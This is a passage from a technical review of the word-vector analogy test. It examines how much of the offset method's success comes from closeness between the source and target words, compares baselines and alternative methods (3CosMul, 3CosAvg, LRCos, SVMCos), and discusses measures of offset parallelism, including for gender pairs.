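- oₐ · o_b is large if the offsets are long and parallel. It is 0.25 in the example.
- oₐ · b measures how far the source word already points in the direction of the offset. It is 0.13 − 0.23 = −0.10 in the example, because king is closer to man than to woman.

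These add up to queen's 0.80. The term oₐ · b is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect which word ranks first. The ranking depends on both closeness to the source word and the match between offsets, although the test is supposed to measure only the match.

Fournier and colleagues averaged each term for each of the 40 BATS relations, using the Google News vectors. Within-pair similarity was positive and large compared with the other terms. The term for the match between offsets varied and was almost always smaller, but it was positive in every relation.

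They then did the same for queen's lead over king, which for vectors of length 1 is

oₐ · o_b − (1 − cos(b, b*))

This is the condition derived above, written as a difference. Vectors of unequal length add a term for the difference in length between b and b*, but it was small enough to ignore. The match between offsets was smaller than the distance between the source and target words, so on average the source word scored higher than the target, as in the worked example (0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10).

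The offsets probably still have something in common. In a space with 300 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within about 10° of a right angle, so an angle of 64° is very unlikely to arise by chance. Fournier and colleagues also point out that the match between offsets can be too weak for the target word to outrank the source word and still reflect a real regularity.

The formula for queen's lead also shows that the result of the unrestricted test depends on how close king and queen are, as well as on direction. If their cosine were 0.76 instead of 0.65 and the other cosines stayed the same, queen would win even with king allowed as an answer. The match between the offsets, oₐ · o_b, would still be 0.25, which is more than the new cosine distance between king and queen, 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

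## How much of the score comes from the answer being close to the source word?

A program that returns the word nearest to king doesn't use man, woman or a gender direction. If it returns "queen", the same answer from the offset method is weak evidence that such a direction exists. On the Google set, this nearest-neighbour baseline scores about 20% to 43% of what the offset method scores, depending on the embedding. For plurals, it scores nearly as much as the offset method.

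### Removing parts of the sum

Linzen compared three skip-gram embeddings that differ only in whether their window covers two, five or ten words on either side. Linzen ran the offset method and several variants of it on each embedding, always with the exclusion rule on.

| Control | For man : woman :: king : ?, it returns the word nearest to | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour baseline (ONLY-B) | king | Whether the answer is just the source word's closest neighbour |
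| IGNORE-A | king + woman | Whether the program needs man |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | king − woman + man | Whether the offset has to point the right way |
| REVERSE | queen − woman + man (the right answer is king) | Whether the relation works equally well backwards |

With the five-word window, the offset method's accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% across the 14 relations. It beat the controls in every relation, but sometimes only slightly. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of the singular noun was the right answer 70% of the time, and Rogers and colleagues put the offset method's improvement on that at only 10 points. Adding the offset backwards, as in cat + banana − bananas, should lead away from the plural "cats", but this still gave the right plural 45% of the time.

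The plural offset has some effect, since reversing it lowers the score by 25 points compared with leaving it out. But most of the plural score would remain without the offset.

IGNORE-A did better than the nearest-neighbour baseline in ten of the 14 relations. That makes sense for a question like Athens : Greece :: Baghdad : ?, where a word close to both Greece and Baghdad is likely to be Iraq. The program can find it without comparing Greece with Athens.

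Linzen reports the offset method's lead over two of the baselines. The last column shows each baseline's own score, which is the offset method's accuracy minus that lead.

| Window | Offset method | Lead over IGNORE-A | Lead over nearest-neighbour baseline | Nearest-neighbour baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

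Of the three embeddings, the one with the lowest analogy score has the largest lead over the baselines, so it gives the best evidence of consistent offsets. Choosing by analogy score would instead favor the five-word window. Results also differ widely between relations, which the averages don't show. For verbs like decrease : decreases, the two-word window scored 0.70 and the ten-word window 0.44. For US cities and their states, the two-word window scored 0.42 and the ten-word window 0.68.

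### Reversing the question

When Linzen swapped the words within both pairs, accuracy fell in most relations, by 0.11 on average. The largest drop was for US cities, from 0.69 to 0.17, and accuracy for the better-known capitals fell from 0.90 to 0.53. Linzen expected no change if the test measured only the offsets, because if the offset from man to woman also leads from king to queen, its opposite should lead from queen to king.

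The formulas from the previous section imply that the drop must come from candidates other than the source and target words. Reversing a question changes the sign of both offsets, so their dot product stays the same, and so does the cosine between king and queen. For vectors of length 1, the source and target words are therefore exactly as close in score in both directions. Only the other candidates change, from the neighbours of king when queen is the answer to the neighbours of queen when king is the answer.

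Linzen's explanation for the US cities is that many cities belong to one state, so two city–state pairs are unlikely to have the same offset. But that mismatch is the same size in both directions, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own. A simpler reason is that Chicago has one state, while Illinois has many cities and the test accepts only one of them. This doesn't explain the capitals, since each country in that relation has one capital.

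Linzen also tested the nearest-neighbour baseline on the reversed analogies. Reversal tended to lower the accuracy of the baseline and the offset method on the same relations, with a correlation of 0.72 across relations.

### The gender relation

Questions about plurals and capital cities make up much of the Google set, but the king − man + woman = queen example is about gender. In *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017) measured each relation against a baseline of this kind, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. They pooled the four question sets described earlier, for a total of 147 relations and about 152,000 questions.

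The study scores answers by mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the expected word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth, so near misses get some credit. The baseline finds the target word's rank among the neighbours of king and among the neighbours of woman, and keeps the better of the two. Choosing the better rank requires knowing the answer, so the baseline is generous and the gains over it are, if anything, too small.

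| Relation | Baseline | Offset method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (Google) | 0.618 | 0.933 | 0.316 |
| Male–female (BATS) | 0.317 | 0.557 | 0.240 |
| Plurals (Google) | 0.711 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| Better-known capitals (Google) | 0.200 | 0.950 | 0.750 |

In both gender relations, closeness alone accounts for more than half of the final score. The offset closes about four-fifths of the remaining gap to a perfect score on the Google set, but only about a third on BATS. Finley and colleagues point out that the version with more distinct words has a lower baseline and a lower gain. The 23 pairs in the Google set are mostly family words, such as brother and sister, so they are probably a favourable sample.

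Finley and colleagues classed 95 of their relations as ordinary word meaning, as opposed to grammar, word formation or names. The average gain for these questions was zero. Gender was the only kind of relation among them with a clear improvement, which they attribute to the English pronouns he and she regularly appearing near masculine and feminine nouns. So the offset does contribute something for king and queen, but the pair is a poor guide to relations of meaning in general.

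### Closeness on BATS

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* includes a nearest-neighbour baseline for BATS. For these two embeddings, the program searched a list of roughly 50,000 to 60,000 words, so it had fewer wrong answers to choose from than in most of the experiments described so far. The table gives the fraction of questions answered correctly.

| Relation type | word2vec, baseline | word2vec, offset method | GloVe, baseline | GloVe, offset method |
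|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.394 | 0.775 | 0.324 | 0.720 |
| Word formation | 0.196 | 0.319 | 0.124 | 0.351 |
| General knowledge | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.262 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

Averaged over the four relation types, the baseline, which ignores the example pair, scores about half as high as the offset method. It scores slightly higher than the offset method on dictionary relations, and also on inflections in the vectors taken from three language models (LLaMA3, Mistral and OLMo), although both methods score only about 0.1 on those inflections.

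Rogers and colleagues grouped the BATS questions by the cosine similarity between the source and target words, then calculated the offset method's accuracy for each group.

| Within-pair similarity | GloVe, share of questions | GloVe, accuracy | word2vec, share of questions | word2vec, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 8.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 11.0% | 4.1% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 13.1% | 7.1% | 11.6% | 1.7% |
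| 0.3–0.4 | 14.0% | 12.1% | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.9% | 17.3% | 16.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 14.0% | 29.7% | 18.0% | 27.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10.1% | 56.2% | 18.4% | 57.8% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10.3% | 77.3% | 9.7% | 78.1% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3.1% | 85.5% | 1.3% | 83.5% |

The offset method usually finds the target word when it is close to the source word and almost never when it is distant. In GloVe, fewer than a quarter of the questions have a within-pair similarity above 0.6, but they account for about 62% of the correct answers. In word2vec, the corresponding figures are 30% and about 75%. King and queen have a cosine similarity of 0.65 in these word2vec vectors, so the famous example falls in the range where the method starts to succeed more than half the time.

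Accuracy was also higher when the source word ranked high among the target's nearest neighbours. In GloVe, the source word was among the ten nearest neighbours for 36.5% of the questions, and accuracy on these questions was 53.3%. For another 41.6%, it was more than 90 places down the list, and accuracy was 6.5%. The corresponding accuracies in word2vec were 58.3% and 2.2%.

Rogers and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher for targets in crowded regions, the opposite of what they expected. They measured crowding by the target's similarity to its fifth-nearest neighbour. In GloVe, accuracy rose from 11.3% where that similarity was between 0.4 and 0.5 to 44.2% where it was between 0.6 and 0.7. In word2vec, it rose only from 23.5% to 28.7% across the two groups that contain nearly all the questions. They call the finding counter-intuitive and have no firm explanation. Crowding may be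 another sign of an easy relation, since a word like "follows" has "follow", "followed" and "following" close by, and one of those is the source word.

### What the correlations can show

Closeness contributes to the score because cos(x, b) is one of the three terms the program adds up, but the size of its contribution can't be determined from the correlations. Linzen's correlation of 0.72 means that changes in the baseline account for about half of the variation in how much the relations lost on reversal. It is also based on only 14 relations, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

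The figures from Rogers and colleagues cover far more questions, but they pool 40 relations. The closest pairs are often inflections, and Fournier and colleagues found that inflections also have the best-matching offsets. An easy relation may therefore have both close pairs and regular offsets, and sorting the pairs by closeness makes the effect of the offsets look like an effect of closeness.

In the same data, GloVe's accuracy also rises with the similarity between the two words of the example pair, from 7.2% when it is below 0.1 to 54.1% when it is between 0.7 and 0.8. But the closeness of man and woman does not bring queen closer to king. Part of this rise probably reflects the kind of relation, since if one singular noun is close to its plural, the next is likely to be too. Accuracy rises much more steeply with the similarity between source and target, though, so their closeness probably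 matters in its own right. Comparing close and distant pairs within a single relation would be a better test.

Linzen's baselines are stronger evidence than either correlation because they remove the offset and keep the questions the same. But they can't show that offsets are irregular. Even if all plural offsets were perfectly parallel, the nearest neighbour would still be right 70% of the time, and the offset method could improve on that by at most 30 percentage points. A high baseline therefore means the analogy score is a bad test of the offsets in that relation.

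### An unrelated offset

Replacing the gender offset with one unrelated to gender also shows what the gender offset adds. *Failing Word Analogies*, a lesson from the chatbot software company Rasa, compares king − man + woman with king − slow + fast. It uses vectors from fastText, a successor to word2vec that also uses the letters inside words. The cosines below are converted from the distances listed in the lesson.

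| Candidate | Cosine with king | Cosine with king − man + woman | Cosine with king − slow + fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| kings | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| queen | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| prince | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| royal | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the meaningless offset from slow to fast, queen is still third on the list, behind king and "kings". Once the program excludes king, it returns "kings" instead of queen, just as it would with no offset. All five words stay near the top because they are close to king, but a reader who saw only the list might credit the arithmetic.

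In Rasa's figures, queen is closer to king − man + woman (cosine 0.65) than to king − slow + fast (cosine 0.55), although Rasa remarks that it seems to be further away.

Adding the gender offset to king slightly lowers the cosine with queen in this embedding, from 0.71 to 0.65. Queen still ranks first because the cosines for other candidates fall much further, by 0.21 for "kings" and 0.26 for "prince". The offset does distinguish feminine from masculine words, but queen is among the top candidates because it is close to king. This comparison uses only one unrelated pair, and a proper control would use many.

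### Multiplying instead of adding

If the offset method relies too much on closeness, a better way of searching might rely on it less. Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative formula, which they call 3CosMul, was the first attempt:

answer = argmax over x ∉ {a, a*, b} of cos(x, b) · cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + ε)

Here ε is 0.001 and prevents division by zero. Levy and Goldberg explain that multiplying has the same effect as taking the logarithm of each cosine before adding, which shrinks differences between large values and enlarges differences between small ones. In their example, London : England :: Baghdad : ?, multiplying ranks Iraq (0.736) above Mosul (0.691).

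But cosines in an embedding can be negative, and the formula doesn't work with negative numbers. For embeddings, Levy and Goldberg first convert each cosine c to (c + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Their example omits this step. With it, Mosul wins again, by about 0.87 to 0.83, because the conversion brings the ratios between small cosines closer to 1, which removes much of the effect.

That may be why the formula helps embeddings only a little. It raised Levy and Goldberg's word2vec scores from 54.0% to 59.1% on the MSR set and from 62.7% to 66.7% on the Google set. With count-based vectors, which have no negative entries and don't need the conversion, scores rose from 29.0% to 56.8% on MSR and from 45.1% to 68.2% on Google.

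On BATS, the formula makes hardly any difference. Using GloVe, Rogers and colleagues got 26.7% accuracy with it and 26.1% with the offset method. The formula's accuracy also depends on closeness almost as much as the offset method's does. It is 1.4% when the similarity between the two words in a pair is below 0.1, and 74.8% when the similarity is between 0.7 and 0.8.

### Averaging many example pairs

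A single example pair differs in more ways than the one that matters. Brother and sister are siblings, for instance, while husband and wife are married. Queen is also the name of a band, as Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, point out, so it appears in contexts where king doesn't. Their first remedy, 3CosAvg, replaces the single offset with the mean offset of all the example pairs:

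answer = argmax over x of cos(x, b + mean of (aᵢ* − aᵢ))

They were surprised that nobody seemed to have tried this, although Mikolov and colleagues had averaged ten pairs in 2013. With skip-gram vectors, averaging raised the mean accuracy over the Google set's 14 relations from 66.6% to 78.3%. The gains on BATS are smaller. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, and its LRCos columns are for the method described next.

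| Relation type | Skip-gram, one offset | Skip-gram, mean offset | Skip-gram, LRCos | GloVe, one offset | GloVe, mean offset | GloVe, LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 | 59.9 | 68.8 | 74.6 |
| Word formation | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| General knowledge | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| Dictionary relations | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.8 |

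Suppose all offsets of a relation have length 1 and any two have a cosine of 0.3, about the average for inflections. Adding one offset then moves the source word 0.3 of the way to the target and 0.95 sideways. Adding the mean of 50 offsets also moves it 0.3 of the way, but only 0.47 sideways. Averaging therefore removes about half of the irrelevant movement, which helps the target beat other words. It doesn't move the sum any further along the line from king to queen, so on average king's lead over queen stays the same.

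Averaging over more examples doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) built 61,250 analogies from 25 medical relations. Many terms in these relations have several correct partners, so the researchers tried averaging over all the partners of the example word. Accuracy improved on some relations, but with GloVe vectors it fell from 0.49 to 0.25 on one and from 0.62 to 0.40 on another. Some wrong answers stayed close to the source word whatever the example pair was, such as "embryonic endoderm" for endoderm, a layer of cells in the embryo. The researchers also found that the multiplicative formula and the offset method performed about equally well on their questions.

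### LRCos

The second method that Drozd and colleagues propose is LRCos, which uses class membership and closeness instead of offsets. It multiplies the two:

score of x = P(x belongs to the target class) · cos(x, b)

The probability comes from logistic regression, a standard way to train a program to sort items into two classes. For the gender relation, the program learns to distinguish the feminine words from their masculine counterparts and an equal number of random words.

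LRCos improves on the offset method for every relation type in the table, and the gain is largest for word formation with skip-gram vectors, where accuracy quadruples. It helps much less with synonyms, which don't form a class. As reported earlier, it scores almost the same on BATS whether or not the program excludes the input words, so it also avoids the most obvious effect of relying on closeness.

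Drozd and colleagues checked by hand which mistakes each method made in four relations. The offset method often returned a neighbour of the source word. For Bach's occupation, it tended to return another composer. Such mistakes made up 62% of its answers about famous people's occupations, compared with 22% for LRCos. For verbs such as follow : follows, 43% of the offset method's answers were another form of an input word, while LRCos made no such mistakes. LRCos more often returned a word of the right class with the wrong meaning, such as "realizes" in place of "happens".

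But LRCos still does best when the target is close. Rogers and colleagues sorted its results by within-pair similarity too:

| Within-pair similarity (GloVe) | Offset method | LRCos |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 12.1% | 36.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 56.2% | 76.4% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 77.3% | 85.6% |

The classifier helps most at moderate distances, where it triples the offset method's accuracy. It hardly helps with the most distant targets, as expected, because the formula still multiplies by cos(x, b). The pattern is the same in word2vec up to a similarity of 0.8. Accuracy drops above that, but those groups contain only a couple of dozen questions.

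Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, measured the two halves of LRCos separately on 19 embeddings. Their score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives some credit to correct words further down the list. On BATS with the Google News vectors, LRCos scored 0.54, the mean offset scored 0.35, and closeness alone (LRCos without its classifier) scored 0.20. The input words were allowed as answers, so closeness alone always ranked the source word first, which put it at a greater disadvantage than in the standard test. Even so, the results show that closeness is far from sufficient and that information about the relation adds a good deal.

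The best method in the same experiments, SVMCos, does use a direction. It finds the flat boundary that best separates source words from target words, then moves the source word a fixed distance at right angles to that boundary. It scored 0.51 on the Google News vectors without a classifier and 0.58 with one, and the classifier version beat LRCos in all 19 embeddings. The points it reached were further from the targets in straight-line distance than the source words were, but they had a higher cosine with the targets and a lower one with the wrong answers nearby. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds by separating the target from its neighbours rather than by predicting where the target lies.

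## Do matched pairs share a direction once closeness is set aside?

One way to set closeness aside is to compare only the directions of the offsets, as Mikolov, Yih and Zweig did on SemEval. Levy and Goldberg, who call this method PairDirection, tested it on word2vec vectors and on vectors that list how strongly a word is associated with each of its neighbours in text.

| Vectors | Method | MSR | Google | SemEval |
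|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Offset method | 53.98% | 62.70% | 38.49% |
| word2vec | Direction alone | 9.26% | 14.51% | 44.77% |
| Word counts | Offset method | 29.04% | 45.05% | 38.54% |
| Word counts | Direction alone | 0.66% | 0.75% | 45.19% |

Direction alone mostly fails on the MSR and Google sets because feminine words that aren't royal can score higher than queen. In the worked example, the offset from king to queen has a cosine of 0.44 with woman − man. A feminine word unrelated to royalty might have cosines of 0.10 with king, 0.60 with woman and 0.25 with man. Its offset from king would then have a cosine of 0.49 with woman − man, which ranks it above queen. The offset method would score the same word at 0.45 and queen at 0.80. One such word among the 189,533 in Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary is enough to make the answer wrong.

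Word2vec gets about 19 times as many Google questions right by direction as the other kind of vectors, but the two do equally well on SemEval, which has no such competing words to exclude. A low score in an open search is therefore poor evidence that offsets share no direction. Fournier and colleagues point out that even when the right answer doesn't have the best-matching offset, we still don't know how similar offsets would have to be for the similarity to be meaningful.

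The "re-" verbs that Rogers and colleagues applied to "marry" raise the same problem. The table shows how close the winning answer and "remarry" each were to the sum for six of the ten example pairs.

| Example pair | Answer | Cosine of answer with sum | Cosine of "remarry" with sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| apply : reapply | remarry | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| engage : reengage | eloped | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| invest : reinvest | marries | 0.59 | 0.57 |
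| adjust : readjust | marrying | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| arrange : rearrange | marrying | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| appear : reappear | marries | 0.65 | 0.55 |

"Remarry" was closer to the sum with "invest", "adjust" and "appear", where the program chose another word, than with "apply", where it chose "remarry". So whether the program gets the answer right depends on the competing words as well as on the offset. The offsets of "re-" verbs differ from pair to pair, as all offsets in a real embedding do. To find out how much they differ compared with the offsets of unrelated words, one has to measure the offsets themselves, because a single target word can't show this.

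### Offset concentration

Fournier and colleagues begin with the obvious measure. They scale every offset in a relation to length 1, take the cosine between each offset and each of the others, and average the results:

offset concentration = 1 / (N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

Here N is the number of word pairs and oᵢ is the scaled offset of pair i. A BATS relation has 50 pairs, which gives 1,225 different comparisons. The score is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if their directions are unrelated.

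Offsets can be fairly parallel even if the embedding contains nothing about which words belong together. Country names occur in similar contexts and tend to form one cluster, and names of capitals tend to form another. Every offset from a country to a capital then starts in one cluster and ends in the other, so even mismatched pairs such as France → Beijing and China → Paris point in much the same direction.

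A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Put every country at distance 1 from the centre of the countries, each in its own random direction, and do the same for the capitals. Let the two centres be a distance D apart. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so an offset from any country to any capital has a squared length of about D² + 2, and the dot product of two such offsets is about D². The cosine between them is therefore about

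D² / (D² + 2)

That is 1/3 if D is 1 and 2/3 if D is 2. The offsets become more parallel as the clusters move apart, even though the model contains no information about which city is the capital of which country.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) found this pattern in NLLB-200, a model that translates between about 200 languages. The study measured how parallel the offset between two concepts, such as fire and water, was across 135 languages. That score correlated at 0.84 with the distance between the two concepts' centres, so the study added a comparison with unrelated concepts whose centres were about equally far apart.

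### Why plots of word pairs look so convincing

Papers often illustrate analogies with a two-dimensional plot in which the lines joining countries to capitals, or men to women, all run in the same direction. Schluter warns that such plots are easy to produce whether or not the embedding contains the analogy. They usually come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and they show only the top two.

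If the data consist of two clusters, the direction with the most variation usually runs from one cluster to the other. The plot preserves that distance but drops nearly all the differences within each cluster, which are spread over hundreds of other dimensions. Any line in the plot from the first cluster to the second therefore runs roughly along the same axis.

In the model above with D = 1, the real angle between two offsets is about 70°. With 50 pairs and 300 dimensions, lines in the plot would typically tilt only about 13° from the axis joining the clusters, according to a rough calculation. The lines would look nearly parallel even though the pairs are random, and shuffling the capitals would produce an equally convincing plot.

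Running PCA on the whole vocabulary avoids this problem, but Schluter points out that the resulting plane has no particular connection to the word pairs, so even parallel offsets might be almost perpendicular to it and hardly show up. Fournier and colleagues add that real embeddings combine offsets about as long as the word vectors with high similarity within each pair, and a flat drawing can't show both at once.

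### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

To separate the effect of real pairing from that of clusters, Fournier and colleagues shuffle each relation's target words among its source words, avoiding the true pairs. For example, France might be paired with Beijing and China with Ottawa. Both clusters stay in place, so any parallelism that comes from the clusters alone remains. They make 50 shuffled sets for every relation.

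They then compare two lists of cosines, one for the true offsets and one for a shuffled set. Pairing consistency measures how well the cosines separate the lists:

pairing consistency = average over the 50 shuffled sets of AUC(cosines between true offsets, cosines between shuffled offsets)

AUC, or "area under the curve", is a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of the first group has a higher value than a randomly chosen member of the second, with ties counting as half. A pairing consistency of 1 means every cosine between true offsets is higher than every cosine between shuffled offsets. At 0.5, the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones.

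In the two-cluster model, the pairing consistency score is 0.5 because the partners are arbitrary. Suppose instead that each capital resembles its own country, so that the directions in which France and Paris depart from their cluster centres have a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting France from Paris then cancels much of what is peculiar to France. With D = 1, the cosine between two true offsets rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the cosine between shuffled offsets stays at about 1/3, so the pairing consistency score rises above 0.5.

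### Results for word2vec

The table gives the results for the Google News vectors, averaged over the ten BATS relations of each type. The first row shows pairing consistency, and the other rows show offset concentration.

| Pairs | Inflection | Word formation | General knowledge | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs: pairing consistency | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| True pairs: offset concentration | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
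| Same words with wrong partners | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Targets from another relation of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Targets from a relation of another type | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Random source words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random target words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |

Offset concentration was zero when both words in each pair were random. It was above zero in all the other controls, although their pairs were arbitrary and their pairing consistency was within 0.001 of 0.5. One coherent group of words is therefore enough to make offsets somewhat parallel.

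For inflections, correct pairing clearly matters. Giving the words wrong partners cuts the concentration of their offsets from 0.295 to 0.111, a drop of more than 60%. For general knowledge, wrong partners lower it only from 0.198 to 0.170, so about 86% of the apparent regularity remains even when France is no longer paired with Paris. Pairing the source words with targets from a different general knowledge relation makes the offsets more parallel than the true pairs do, at 0.260. Fournier and colleagues suggest that the mismatched groups may be further apart, which would make the offsets more parallel according to the formula with D.

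The general knowledge score of 0.559 means that two randomly chosen true offsets are more parallel than two randomly chosen shuffled offsets about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It is not the probability of matching France with Paris. If both lists of cosines followed bell curves of the same width, the average true cosine would be about 0.2 standard deviations above the average shuffled one. For inflections, the gap would be about 1.5 standard deviations.

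Fournier and Dunbar revisit these results in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021). They describe the parallelism as weak, with offsets closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but above the level of unmatched pairs. A cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73°, and 0.031 to about 88°.

They also write that embeddings encode regularities above and beyond similarity between words. This is right in that pairing consistency gives no credit to a target just for being the source word's nearest neighbour. But closeness still affects the measure. In the model, true offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones because Paris is closer to France than Beijing is. In the real data, too, relations with higher within-pair similarity have higher pairing consistency. Fournier and colleagues explain that similarity within a pair makes the shared component a larger part of the offset.

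This isn't necessarily a flaw, because if France and Paris differ only in that one is a country and the other its capital, they should share everything else. A stricter test would compare true pairs with wrong pairs that are equally close together. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 0.851 comes from short offsets that contain little besides the relation, and how much comes from anything more specific about the direction.

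Schluter argues that we shouldn't expect vectors trained only on context to form regular pairs. Swapping the vectors for Dane and Frenchman, for instance, would break the analogies but leave the average similarity among nationality words unchanged. Tests of similarity therefore can't detect correct pairing, but it doesn't follow that training has no effect on pairing. Dane and Frenchman occur in different contexts, so swapping their vectors would make them worse at predicting those contexts. The inflection results suggest that training does produce consistent pairs in some relations.

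### Six embeddings compared

Fournier and colleagues ran both measures on the six embeddings they had tested on BATS. Each cell gives offset concentration, then pairing consistency.

| Embedding | Inflection | Word formation | General knowledge | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.295 / 0.851 | 0.156 / 0.679 | 0.198 / 0.559 | 0.031 / 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.345 / 0.860 | 0.237 / 0.710 | 0.255 / 0.623 | 0.004 / 0.550 |
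| dict2vec | 0.099 / 0.700 | 0.079 / 0.630 | 0.213 / 0.628 | 0.024 / 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 0.357 / 0.924 | 0.224 / 0.805 | 0.251 / 0.674 | 0.034 / 0.552 |
| BERT | 0.217 / 0.821 | 0.178 / 0.632 | 0.151 / 0.569 | 0.016 / 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 0.097 / 0.651 | 0.270 / 0.732 | 0.071 / 0.513 | 0.011 / 0.508 |

Numberbatch has the highest pairing consistency in every column, but it ranked only fifth of the six embeddings on inflections in the standard analogy test. Someone choosing an embedding by that score would have rejected the one with the most regular pairs. Numberbatch draws on a database of facts about how words are related, which may give it an advantage that plain text doesn't provide, but no such advantage showed up on the standard test.

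The measures also rank types of relation differently. With word2vec and GloVe, general knowledge scores higher than word formation on the standard test and on offset concentration, but lower on pairing consistency. Fournier and colleagues think the higher analogy scores for general knowledge probably come from the way whole categories cluster. That fits the controls, in which most of the concentration for general knowledge remained after shuffling.

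No embedding scores above 0.552 on synonyms, opposites and other dictionary relations. These relations mostly have no separate classes of source and target words. Either word in the pair sofa and couch could equally well be the source, for example, so such pairs seem unlikely to share a direction.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about directions is well defined only for a particular model, place in the model, feature and dataset. The table supports them, since the offsets between GPT-2's word vectors are fairly consistent for word formation but have almost no consistency for general knowledge. The question of whether GPT-2 "has" linear relations therefore has no single answer.

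### Is gender an exception?

The male–female relation is one of the ten general knowledge relations in BATS, but Fournier and colleagues don't report its score separately. It could be much more regular than the average relation, which scores 0.559.

The best available figure comes from Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. They compared the offsets of ten common gender pairs, including she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, in the Google News vectors. The average cosine was 0.5, compared with 0.00 (standard deviation 0.09) for 100,000 sets of four random words. So these gender offsets are considerably more parallel than those of a typical inflection.

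An average cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, at which the target and source words tie in the unrestricted test if the offsets have equal length. The average may also overstate how consistent the relation is, since three of the ten pairs on the list are forms of the same pronoun (she–he, her–his and herself–himself). The list doesn't include king and queen, whose offset has a cosine of about 0.44 with woman − man in the worked example.

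*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* used the same ten pairs and stated that "gender pair differences are not parallel in practice". The paper says this is because different pairs have different associations, some words have other uses (one can man a station or grandfather in a regulation), and word counts in any finite text are partly random. Even so, a single principal component explained most of the variance in the ten offsets.

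The two studies aren't independent evidence, because they found much the same thing in two ways. If ten offsets of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.5, a single direction must account for at least 55% of their total squared length. Neither study compared the true pairs with shuffled ones. *Man is to Computer Programmer* used random vectors as its control, and Zhang and colleagues used random words. These controls rule out chance, but the shared direction could still come from how the words cluster.

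In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) took the ten most common unambiguous male names and the ten most common female names in a GloVe embedding and paired them at random. No pairing was correct, since a name like John has no true female counterpart. The offsets still showed a pattern similar to that of real gender pairs, with one dominant direction. Dev and Phillips then subtracted the average vector of the male names from that of the female names, without pairing them. The result had a cosine of 0.81 with the direction from ordinary gender pairs, an angle of about 36°.

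So one can find most of a gender direction just by comparing a group of feminine words with a group of masculine words, and that is enough for many purposes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer*, for example, crowdworkers listed 100 words that are male or female by definition, such as waitress and menswear. Checking whether each word was closer to woman or to man classified 90% of them correctly. But a difference between two groups doesn't link king to queen in particular. LRCos uses this kind of information to look for a feminine word, and relies on closeness to king to choose among them.

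The direction also depends on which pair defines it. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 animal words, such as hen and rooster, and reported that woman − man put 20 on the correct side, while female − male put only 14 there, barely better than guessing. They also sorted 320 professions into male-leaning and female-leaning, and replacing man and woman with king and queen changed the result for 91. If the two offsets were parallel, every result would have stayed the same.

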